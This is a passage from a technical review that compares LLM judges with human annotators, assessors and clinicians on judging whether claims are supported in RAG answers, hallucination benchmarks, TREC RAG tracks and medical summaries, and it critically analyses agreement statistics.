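Many of the ambiguous claims had problems that make support hard to define, such as missing context, vague wording and rounded numbers. Whether one claim counted as supported depended on the reader knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. The reviewers initially agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the claims they examined.

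Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared. These were the top five by macro F1 on the original labels:

| Model | Original labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 (32B) | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) |
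| R1-Llama3.3 (70B) | 69.7% (5th) | 81.7% (4th) |

The correction probably favours LLMs somewhat. Reviewers checked a claim only if an LLM's verdict differed from its label, so they did not check wrong labels that only *MiniCheck* had contradicted. Seo and colleagues excluded the four LLMs used for screening from the ranking, but other LLMs are likely to give some of the same verdicts. The same selection helps to explain why o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4% on the ambiguous claims, where guessing would give around 50%, because a similar model's verdict had already differed from the label on these claims.

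Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets. They had already discarded about 42% of the original claims as not clearly verifiable on their own, and they did not review claims on which all four models agreed with the label.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, a re-annotation of RAGTruth in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the original answers. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Missed errors alone seem unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, so the new annotators probably also applied a stricter or more fine-grained standard. If the first annotators had missed nine out of ten errors at random, they would rarely have marked the same spans, yet their agreement on spans was 78.8%.

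Yu and colleagues then relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers themselves. An LLM flagged 1,546 answers where its verdict differed from the original label, and two of them reviewed those. They kept the original labels for the rest, and a spot check of 70 of these found almost no errors. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones.

Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous claims from the sample they reviewed, yet the number of supported claims still rose from about 870 to 897, while unsupported claims fell from about 870 to 693. The original annotators had more often been too strict than too lenient, whereas RAGTruth's annotators had been too lenient. A likely reason is that the tasks differed. Someone checking one claim against a long document can miss the sentence that supports it, while someone searching six whole answers for errors can overlook some of them.

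The new RAGTruth labels also disagree about which judge is better. Yu and colleagues' detector splits an answer into claims and has an LLM check each claim against parts of the context and then against all of it. They ran it with two models:

| Labels | GPT-4o mini, F1 | GLM-4.7, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 0.776 | 0.887 |
| Yu and colleagues' relabelled set (2,675 answers) | 0.845 | 0.795 |

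GLM-4.7 caught at least 98% of the hallucinated answers in both sets, but according to the labels, a third of its flags on the larger set were false alarms. The sets differ in content, since only the larger one includes business descriptions, but a judge that flags more answers also scores better against stricter labels. A developer's choice between these two models would depend on whose labels they used.

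Newer benchmarks have the same problem with human labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one in which annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. Some of these mistakes would disappear when the researchers merged the four labels into two, but a single annotator's labels are a poor standard for evaluating a judge that may be more accurate.

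Some researchers now use judges to supply the labels. *LEMON* (2026), which studies how to detect hallucinations in models that a detector has not seen before, used Qwen2.5-32B to label answers from three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover. In a manually checked sample, most of the flagged spans were genuine errors and clear misses were rare. The typical mistake was to flag supported text. This method extends a benchmark with little manual labelling, but where a judge makes the same mistakes as Qwen, these labels would count them as correct.

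## Human assessors and LLM judges on the same answers at TREC

At TREC, research groups answer a shared set of questions with their own RAG systems and submit the answers for grading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the event and provides the human assessors. In 2024, GPT-4o graded the same answers as the NIST assessors. These answers came from dozens of systems and, unlike the summaries in FaithBench, were not chosen for their difficulty. The results therefore show how far GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, both on single sentences and on the ranking of systems.

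Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human assessors with LLM judges on 45 runs, each containing one system's answers to all the questions. The 36 questions came from Bing's search logs and had no short factual answer. For example, one asked how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The systems drew on a collection of about 113.5 million web passages, most 500 to 1,000 characters long, and had to cite passages sentence by sentence.

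The assessors compared each sentence with a passage it cited and chose one of three grades:

- Full support: the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage supports some of it.
- No support: the passage supports none of it.

GPT-4o chose from the same three options and had to answer with only a label. Its prompt included a suggested check, whether "according to the citation" could go in front of the sentence, which is close to the test Rashkin and colleagues proposed. NIST had trained the assessors for this task but did not match them to subjects they knew professionally, so the study compares GPT-4o with trained assessors, not experts.

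For 22 of the questions, the assessors assigned 6,742 labels without seeing GPT-4o's. For the other 14, they assigned another 4,165 after seeing GPT-4o's label, which they could keep or change.

A system could cite up to 20 passages for one sentence. Reading them all would have cost too much, so the assessors and GPT-4o graded only the first.

### Weighted precision and recall

To score an answer, Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. If $s_i$ is the value for sentence $i$, $n$ is the number of sentences and $c$ is the number that have a citation, then

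$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum s_i}{c} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum s_i}{n}$$

A sentence without a citation gets 0 automatically. In the paper's example, the first of an answer's three sentences cites a passage that partially supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

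Precision and recall are the same if every sentence has a citation, but they can be far apart if a system cites rarely. One of the organisers' GPT-4o runs had a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.401 because it left roughly two in five sentences uncited.

Precision is supposed to penalise systems for citing too much, but it can't when only the first citation counts. A system can add 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering its score.

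### Agreement on single sentences

When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. A second paper on the same data, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), breaks this down:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
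| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

Neither paper gives a kappa for these labels, but the published counts allow one to be calculated. The assessors used "no support", "partial" and "full" for 34.7%, 24.5% and 40.8% of sentences, while GPT-4o used them for 18.0%, 35.9% and 46.1%. Chance agreement is therefore about 34%, and kappa is about 0.33, which is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. With post-editing, agreement is 72%, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.57.

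Thakur and colleagues call the agreement high, which seems too generous for the labels made from scratch, though the three-point scale makes the task harder than a yes-or-no decision. Merging partial and no support into one label raises agreement to 73.9% and kappa to 0.47. With linear weights on all three grades, kappa is 0.43.

In 83% of the disagreements, either the assessor or GPT-4o had chosen the middle grade, "partial support". Only 7.4% of all sentences got "full support" from one and "no support" from the other.

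GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave 30.8% of sentences a higher label than the assessor did, and 13.2% a lower one. When it answered "partial support", the assessor was more likely to have chosen "no support" (42%) than "partial support" (33%). The assessors agreed with 76% of its "no support" verdicts, but it gave that verdict to only 39% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

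One of these disagreements concerned the claim that Swift became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a breakup, but it doesn't mention her later choices. The assessor's label was "no support" and GPT-4o's was "partial". GPT-4o's label seems to be right under the written definitions, because the passage supports part of the sentence.

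### Agreement on the ranking of systems

The same labels produced very similar rankings of the systems. These are the values of Kendall's tau between the assessors' scores and GPT-4o's:

| | Precision, from scratch | Recall, from scratch | Precision, post-edited | Recall, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Single answers | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.611 | 0.671 |

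Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.884 means the two graders put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order. They did the same for about 73% of pairs of individual answers.

Averaging explains most of the difference. GPT-4o scored sentences 0.11 higher than the assessors on average, but a shift that affects every run equally doesn't change their order. The gap between the two graders also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. If those variations were independent, averaging over the roughly 150 labels made from scratch for each run would reduce their effect on the run's score to about 0.03. The runs were much further apart than that, with precision scores from the assessors ranging from below 0.15 to 0.79.

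The published scores broadly fit this account. GPT-4o gave every run a higher precision than the assessors did, usually by 0.05 to 0.17. The gap varied more than it would if the errors were independent, so GPT-4o was probably more lenient towards some systems than others. Rankings changed most in the middle of the table, where scores were close together. One run fell from 13th place under the assessors to 19th under GPT-4o, and another rose from 26th to 20th.

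These rankings leave out the run webis-manual, which GPT-4o gave a precision of 0.70 and the assessors put last. The tables list an average of 14 sentences per answer for this run under GPT-4o and fewer than two under the assessors. It looks as if the assessors graded only a few of its answers and the rest counted as zero. The published tau of 0.884 matches the tables only without this run, and including it would lower tau to about 0.84. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the gap between its two scores doesn't reflect a disagreement about support.

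Recall has a higher tau than precision in all four comparisons. Uncited sentences probably contribute to this difference, since they automatically get 0 from both graders.

Post-editing raised agreement between human assessors and LLM judges on sentences and on single answers, but their rankings of whole runs agreed less than before. This is probably because post-editing covered only 14 questions, so each run's average was based on fewer sentences and was less stable.

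### The re-assessment of 537 disagreements

When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements per question, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B label the same sample, using GPT-4o's prompt.

| Compared on disagreements only | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| New person and GPT-4o: same label | 51% | 52% |
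| New person and assessor: same label | 31% | 37% |
| New person and GPT-4o: kappa | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| New person and assessor: kappa | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Llama and GPT-4o: kappa | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama and assessor: kappa | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The new person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

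Some of the assessors' labels were plainly mistakes. Assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support" for sentences that the passage confirmed. For example, one answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage listed them as "Taylor Swift, 19 & Joe Jonas, 19", but the assessor chose "no support". Assessors also occasionally chose "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic.

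GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes missed the end of a sentence and chose "full support" when the passage lacked the last detail. It also chose "partial support" for passages that shared a sentence's theme but supported none of its content. This may explain many of the cases where the assessor had chosen "no support".

These examples don't establish which grader was more accurate overall. The new person was lenient, choosing "full support" for half of the sample, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of it. Where the assessors had graded from scratch and disagreed with GPT-4o, GPT-4o gave the higher label about 70% of the time, so anyone with a lenient standard would tend to side with it. Someone who chose "full support" every time without reading anything would have matched GPT-4o in about 36% of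 those disagreements and the assessor in about 24%. Some of the new person's agreement with GPT-4o may therefore reflect a similar standard for how much support is enough, rather than more careful reading.

The kappas are also lower than they would be on ordinary sentences, because the sample contains only items on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. Anyone who matches GPT-4o on an item must therefore differ from the assessor. The values are useful for comparing the two graders, but they are not estimates of how well people agree on support in general.

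Nobody re-examined the 56% of sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o had agreed. If all of those shared labels were right, and the new person was right about every disagreement, GPT-4o would have labelled about 78% of the sentences correctly and the assessors about 70%. Both assumptions are optimistic, because an assessor and GPT-4o can make the same mistake and the new person can also be wrong. The conference paper calls this person an expert, but neither paper mentions any professional knowledge of the topics.

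Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence that GPT-4o's labels are correct. Both models labeled about half of the sample "partial support", and two language models given the same prompt can easily lean toward the same label. Thakur and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that different LLMs tend to give similar labels.

The study would have been more informative if a second NIST assessor had labelled a random sample of all the sentences from scratch. If the two assessors also agreed on only 56% of labels, GPT-4o would agree with an assessor about as often as another assessor does. If they agreed on 80%, GPT-4o would be clearly worse. The study can't distinguish between these cases.

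Because the graders checked only the first citation, the score can understate how well an answer is supported, even when both graders agree. One sentence stated that John Mayer was 11 years older than Swift, that the age gap and his reputation as a playboy strained the relationship, and that she felt taken advantage of. It cited three passages. The first gives the age gap and calls him a playboy, but the excerpt in the paper doesn't mention any strain. Both graders chose "partial support", which is correct for that passage. The other two passages may have supported the rest of the sentence.

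### Seeing the model's label first

The 72% agreement from post-editing is weak evidence that GPT-4o is accurate, because the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. An assessor who is hesitating between "partial" and "no support" can easily settle for whichever one GPT-4o chose.

One-step disagreements fell from 36.6% of sentences to 20.4%, while disagreements between "full" and "no support" stayed almost the same (7.4% and 7.6%). These published figures are consistent with assessors accepting GPT-4o's label in borderline cases and overruling it when it seemed badly wrong.

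A more favourable explanation is that the label helped assessors notice text they would otherwise have missed. If so, the share of sentences that GPT-4o rated fully supported and the assessor rated unsupported should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%. However, the two conditions used different questions, so neither pattern is conclusive. A fair test would give assessors the same sentences with and without a label, and would sometimes deliberately show them a wrong label.

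Thakur and colleagues had a new person re-assess disagreements in which an assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and changed it. The new person agreed with GPT-4o's original label 52% of the time and with the assessor's correction 37% of the time. These results don't support Thakur and colleagues' suggestion that assessors who saw GPT-4o's label overruled it only when it had made an obvious mistake. If most of the corrections had fixed obvious mistakes, the new person should have preferred the corrections.

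The labels made from scratch are therefore better evidence of how far GPT-4o agrees with an assessor. The post-edited labels mainly show what happens when people and a model grade together, which may still be a sensible way to save time.

The same problem can affect other TREC data. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page lists several conditions for the 2024 judgements of whether passages were relevant to a question. In one, assessors worked entirely by hand, while in others they knew that UMBRELA, an automatic relevance judge, had labelled a passage "Related" or "Highly Relevant". The data file records the condition for each judgement, so researchers can test a new judge against only the fully manual labels.

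### The 2025 track

In 2025, the questions became two- or three-sentence descriptions of what someone wanted to know. One was about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment and training change athletes. Answers could be up to 400 words. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports support scores from both NIST assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 17 of these questions. The grades and formulas were the same as in 2024, and again only the first citation counted.

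Upadhyay and colleagues describe the tau between the human and LLM run scores as high. It is about 0.82 for precision and 0.84 for recall when calculated from the published scores of the 55 runs that both graded, slightly below the 2024 values for assessment from scratch. The overview doesn't tabulate matching and differing labels for individual sentences, so the 2025 results can't show whether agreement at that level improved.

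The judge was again more lenient. GPT-OSS 120B gave all 55 runs a higher recall than the assessors did, by 0.13 on average. These are some of the runs:

| Run | Recall from assessors | Recall from GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.844 | 0.952 |
| selector-agent-trim | 0.487 | 0.567 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.484 | 0.793 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412 | 0.680 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.091 | 0.107 |

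The gap between the assessors' and the judge's scores for a run varied from less than 0.02 to 0.31. Upadhyay and colleagues write that the run scores fall close to the diagonal, where both graders would give the same score, but some runs are farther from it than others. The third run in the table ranked 17th according to the assessors and 6th according to the judge. The assessors also scored selector-agent-trim 0.07 above hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, while the judge scored it 0.11 below. A developer choosing between these two systems would therefore have picked a different one depending on the grader, even though tau over the whole table was 0.84.

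In the track's relevance judgements, the LLMs and the human assessors often gave passages different grades but ranked search systems similarly. The organisers used an ensemble of several LLMs to grade how many parts of a question each passage covered, on a scale from 0 to 4, which measures relevance rather than support. What appears to be the same ensemble gave the same grade as the assessors only 27% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. Yet when the two sets of grades were each used to rank 46 search systems by the quality of their top 30 results, the rankings had a tau of about 0.92, calculated from the published scores.

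TREC Auto-Judge, a follow-up project, also focuses mainly on ranking. The pilot, scheduled to run until the end of January 2026, invited researchers to submit automatic judges for four of the 2025 tracks. It planned to score them by tau against the official leaderboards, along with other measures. This is a sensible way to test judges that will compare systems, but not judges that will flag individual claims.

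A system that ranks high for support doesn't necessarily give useful answers. The assessors and GPT-OSS 120B both ranked no-llm-refined first for support. According to its makers' abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), it was a simple baseline that joined retrieved text together and then refined the result, and it covered the questions less well than their main system. It came last among the 20 runs manually evaluated for completeness, with 6% of the essential facts. The run that came first for completeness, with 39%, ranked 35th of 55 for support.

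## Comparisons with experts in medicine, public health and law

The TREC results come from trained assessors, not experts, and don't show how often two assessors would agree. In several studies in medicine and public health, two or more clinicians or other specialists rate the same items as the judge, so the judge's agreement with an expert can be compared with the agreement between experts. However, many of these studies measure something other than whether a source supports a claim.

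### UK public health guidance

Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, compared a judge with two experts on answers about official UK public health guidance. Their questions come from 687 government documents, and each question has one passage that answers it. Eleven language models wrote free-text answers from passages that a search had found. GPT-OSS-120B, which also graded the 2025 TREC answers, then passed or failed each answer on four criteria. Two reviewers, whom the paper describes only as human experts, independently marked the same 100 answers. Everyone worked from the question, the answer, a reference answer and the one relevant passage. These are the kappas:

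| Criterion | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On faithfulness, the judge agreed with each expert slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. With only 100 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between the two experts runs from 0.43 to 0.75, and the intervals for the judge's agreement with each expert largely overlap it.

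The judge's agreement with the first expert was close to chance on factual consistency, although this criterion sounds nearly the same as faithfulness. The two definitions cover different parts of the answer. In this study, an answer is faithful if it adds no claim, advice or information that is missing from the passage. It is factually consistent if the parts that relate to the passage are accurate and keep the passage's intended meaning.

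Suppose the passage tells people with a stomach bug to stay at home until 48 hours after their symptoms stop. An answer that repeats this and adds "drink plenty of water" fails on faithfulness but passes on factual consistency, because it gives the passage's advice correctly. An answer that says "48 hours after your symptoms start" fails on factual consistency, and arguably on faithfulness too, since the passage contains no such advice.

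A judge therefore has to separate additions from distortions to apply the second criterion, factual consistency, correctly. If it failed answers for harmless additions under this criterion too, it would agree well with the experts on the first criterion and badly on the second. The published figures don't show whether this happened. Rare errors can lower kappa, but they can't fully explain the judge's low agreement here, because the two experts marked the same 100 answers and still reached a kappa of 0.46 with each other.

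Both kinds of error make an answer unfaithful in the usual sense, and the distortions may be more dangerous. The factual consistency row suggests that this judge often missed, or wrongly reported, changes in meaning. A developer who saw only the faithfulness row would think that the judge checked answers against guidance about as well as an expert.

Feldman and colleagues write that the judge performs within the range of human disagreement on both faithfulness and completeness. That is fair for faithfulness, but on completeness both of the judge's kappas are nearly 0.2 below the experts' 0.76. They also call factual consistency the hardest criterion for both humans and the judge, although the experts agreed less on clarity than on factual consistency.

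The faithfulness result also covers an easier task than a normal RAG check. The answering models received up to fifteen passages, but the judge and the experts saw only one, so an answer that took correct advice from another passage failed. Even the best model passed only 64% of the time. The pass rate dropped sharply when the search had ranked the relevant passage low, as one would expect if models were using the passages above it. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't distinguish an invented statement from one that another document supports.

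The kappas of 0.64 and 0.71 show that a judge and an expert can often agree on whether an answer goes beyond one known passage when they have a reference answer to help them. With fifteen passages, the support for a claim could be in any of them, and both the experts and the judge would have more chances to overlook it.

### Hospital summaries and patient records

VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, comes closer to a full check of claims against a large source. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes the study. For each of 100 hospital patients, Chung and colleagues took the clinician's account of the hospital stay and had a language model write another from the patient's record. They split both texts into sentences or smaller claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled them, which took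 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

For each statement, a search retrieved facts from the record, and the judge used only those facts to decide whether the statement was supported. Agreement with the clinicians improved as the search returned more facts, so some of the disagreement may come from the search rather than from the judge.

Agreement between clinicians ranged from 66.6% on sentences that clinicians wrote to 88.5% on short claims from the model's text. The best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' reference labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of short claims. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, quote a slightly higher 93.2% for the same system.

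The clinicians' figures compare individuals with each other, while the judge's figures compare it with a reference based on several people's labels, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's. The figures therefore don't establish that the judge was better than a clinician. If three experts and a judge are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, any two experts agree on 82% of the questions, but the judge agrees with the experts' majority on 87.8%, almost six points more, even though it is exactly as accurate as each expert.

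These percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement. VeriFact had particular trouble with negative labels, which are the ones a faithfulness check is meant to find.

The system often labelled statements in the clinicians' own text as "not supported". Genovese and colleagues attribute this to clinicians mentioning details that the record doesn't contain. A doctor who examined the patient may well know things that nobody wrote down, so these verdicts may be correct.

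Agreement was higher for sentences than for short claims, but Genovese and colleagues report that 19.8% of the sentences were not valid statements to check, compared with 0.4% of the short claims.

### Whether a summary contains the key facts

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, made a fairer comparison between a judge and a single expert, but they measured something different, which was whether discharge summaries included key facts. For each of 30 inpatients at Stanford, senior physicians picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Two AI systems each wrote a summary for every patient. Seven attending physicians then read the 60 summaries and marked each key fact as present or absent. Ten language models did the same, and their marks were combined by majority vote.

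The panel of models judged whether each summary included a given key fact, but didn't check the summaries against the patients' notes. A summary could therefore contain all three key facts and an invented fourth, and still get a perfect score. The models also checked for statements that contradicted a key fact, but the agreement figures cover only whether the facts were present.

Even so, the result has some bearing on faithfulness, since checking whether a summary contains a fact is much like checking whether a passage supports a claim. The task is simpler than most RAG checks because the summary is shorter than a patient's notes and a physician has already chosen the fact.

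On the summaries from the system that used GPT-4o, the panel of models agreed with the majority of the seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81. Grolleau and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other six, which gave an average kappa of 0.67. This avoids the problem with VeriFact, because the models and the individual physicians are both compared with a group's majority. The models still have a small advantage, since seven physicians make a slightly better reference than six.

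The difference of 0.15 (the paper computes it from unrounded values) has a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.29, so the panel was probably at least as good as a typical physician at this task. The data don't establish that it was better.

On the summaries from the second system, which used DeepSeek-R1, the panel's kappa was 0.75, which is 0.02 above the single-physician figure. Grolleau and colleagues had decided in advance to call the panel "non-inferior" if it was less than 0.10 worse than a physician. They report non-inferiority for both systems, with P < 0.001. For the second system, however, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.15, which extends just past the −0.10 limit and is too wide to be consistent with such a small P value.

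The ten models together agreed with the physicians substantially better than any single model did, so a developer who runs only one judge probably won't get a kappa of 0.81.

### Questions after surgery

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with one clinical expert. Four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 150 questions in the style of patients recovering from surgery. One was the unmodified model, one had extra training on postoperative questions, one used RAG, and the last combined the training with RAG. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the faithfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and separately rated how much hallucination it contained. The expert, who didn't know which system had written which answer, rated both as well.

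Both of them rated the answers against reference answers rather than the retrieved passages. The researchers had prepared the reference answers from the same collection of patient-education materials. An answer could therefore lose points for advice that the passages supported but the reference answer left out.

The table shows the rank correlation between the judge and the clinician. The last column gives the standard deviation of the clinician's faithfulness ratings.

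| System | Faithfulness | Hallucination | Spread of the clinician's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| Extra training | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| RAG | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Extra training and RAG | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The correlation on faithfulness may have dropped for the better systems because nearly all their answers got high ratings, which left little variation for the judge and the clinician to agree about. This is a simpler explanation than the one Prabha and colleagues suggest, that automated evaluation may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. If both sets of ratings had random errors of the same size for every system, large enough to produce the correlation of 0.90 for the unmodified model, the correlation for the combined system would have fallen to roughly 0.5. It fell only to 0.73, so the judge's ratings may have been at least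 as close to the clinician's for the better systems as for the unmodified model.

The 0.90 probably also overstates how well the judge agrees with clinicians. Thirty of the 150 questions had nothing to do with surgery, and the correct response was to decline them. The unmodified model had no instruction to decline and answered all thirty. Such answers differ completely from a reference answer that declines, so a judge and a clinician can easily agree on a very low rating.

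No second expert rated the answers for faithfulness, so agreement between experts on it can't be measured. Three clinicians did mark whether each answer was medically correct, and their kappa (in a version for three raters) was 0.62 for the unmodified model, 0.41 with extra training, 0.68 with RAG and 0.45 with both. These figures show that clinicians can disagree considerably about whether these answers are correct.

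### Quality ratings of clinical texts

Many medical studies have the judge fill in a quality questionnaire. A common one, PDSQI-9, has nine items for summaries of patient records, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, organised and properly cited. Croxford and colleagues used it to compare clinicians' scores with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on summaries drawn from several documents. Genovese and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). This coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries rather than between raters. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, and the physicians took about ten minutes.

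This agreement is strong, but it concerns overall quality. Accuracy and citation are only part of the questionnaire, and neither item requires a judgement on each claim. Combining different items can also raise the agreement coefficient. If the judge and the experts both rate summaries high for organisation and low for citation, their scores will correlate even if the judge can't tell a well-cited summary from a badly cited one.

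For this reason, Pakull and colleagues looked at each criterion separately in their audit, published in November 2026. They tested six open-weight models on German texts from a university hospital, with clinicians' ratings as the reference. The coefficients below are Gwet's AC1 or AC2, and the judges' column gives the range across models and prompts.

| Texts | Experts and items | Between experts | Judges and experts |
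|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports | 3 or 4 clinicians, 105 summaries | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Summaries of nursing notes | at least 4 raters, 97 summaries | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Pairs of discharge summaries | 4 clinicians, 35 pairs | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Letters to cancer patients | 2 oncologists, 710 sections | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

The nursing figure between experts covers the criteria on a five-point scale. On two yes-or-no questions about stigmatising language, the experts reached 0.96.

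None of these criteria measures support claim by claim. The closest is "accurate", on which the judges did poorly. Their AC2 on the nursing summaries was between 0.45 and 0.68 across the models and prompts Pakull and colleagues used. One of the better judges, GPT-OSS-120B with example ratings in its prompt, rated accuracy higher than the clinicians did, by an average of 0.66 points on a five-point scale for the report summaries and 0.56 points for the nursing summaries.

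The article doesn't state clearly which source documents the judges received. For the nursing summaries, the judges must have received the original notes, because one question was whether the original contained stigmatising language. For the other texts, the article describes a judge that receives a text and a criterion. Without the underlying report, a judge couldn't detect a plausible statement that the report contradicts, though it could recognise an implausible one.

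Ratings can differ considerably even where the coefficients in this table are high. The clinicians who rated the report summaries had an AC2 of 0.96, but Pakull and colleagues put the average human error on those ratings at 0.53 points. The two figures are compatible because quadratic weights treat a one-point difference as minor. All the judges had significantly larger errors than the human average on the report summaries. On the nursing summaries, most of them were about as close to the experts' median rating as the human benchmark was.

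The letters show a different weakness of these coefficients. Two oncologists marked sections with major or critical errors, and a section counted as wrong if either had marked it. The judge that found the most errors caught 90% of them, yet it had the lowest AC1, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. Another judge caught only 13%, but missed errors don't lower AC1 much when errors are rare. If a tenth of the sections contain an error, a judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.89, the same as the oncologists' AC1 with each other.

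Pakull and colleagues also estimated that replacing the experts with a judge would change 57.2% of the ratings on the first two sets of texts and 41.7% of the preferred summaries in the pairs. They conclude that these judges are not a safe substitute for experts, which seems right for the pairs and for accuracy ratings. But a single clinician would also change many of the panel's ratings, given an average human error of half a point or more, so the 57.2% needs to be compared with that rate.

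Human raters had trained with a codebook that explained each criterion. Surprisingly, adding its explanations to the judges' prompts moved the judges' ratings of the summaries further from the experts'. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the written rules overrode the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "accurate".

### The range across healthcare studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026. In ten of them, the kappa between judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. In 13 studies that reported raw agreement, it ranged from 66% to 96%.

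These figures come from a small part of the literature and from very different tasks. The kappa of 0.88 is for grading the quality of medical images, and the kappa of 0.59 is for judging educational dialogues and personalised discharge summaries. The range also leaves out weaker results from the same studies, such as a judge whose kappa dropped from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the medical concepts it had to check. The kappas of 0.06 and 0.17 for factual consistency in the UK study are far below the range.

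The study at the bottom of the range reported a kappa of 0.59 and 80% raw agreement. Label imbalance may not have lowered the kappa, although Li and colleagues use the study to show how kappa falls when one label dominates. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, close to the 50% expected if two raters each used two labels equally often.

Concrete questions tend to produce better agreement than vague ones. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Brake and Schaaf in which three medical experts and two other people looked for contradictions within 40 clinical notes. The judge, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 1.00 for contradictions about the patient's gender and 0.79 for age, but only 0.32 for parts of the body. Deciding whether "left knee" and "lower leg" conflict takes more judgement than comparing two ages. The judge needed no outside source because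 each contradiction was within a single note.

In another study in the same review, by Diekmann and colleagues, three experts rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, five LLM judges matched the experts' median label for 97.6% of answers on agreement with the scientific consensus, 68.2% on missing content and 48.6% on empathy. Hardly any answers contradicted the consensus, which made high agreement on that criterion easier to reach. Again, nobody compared the answers with a retrieved source.

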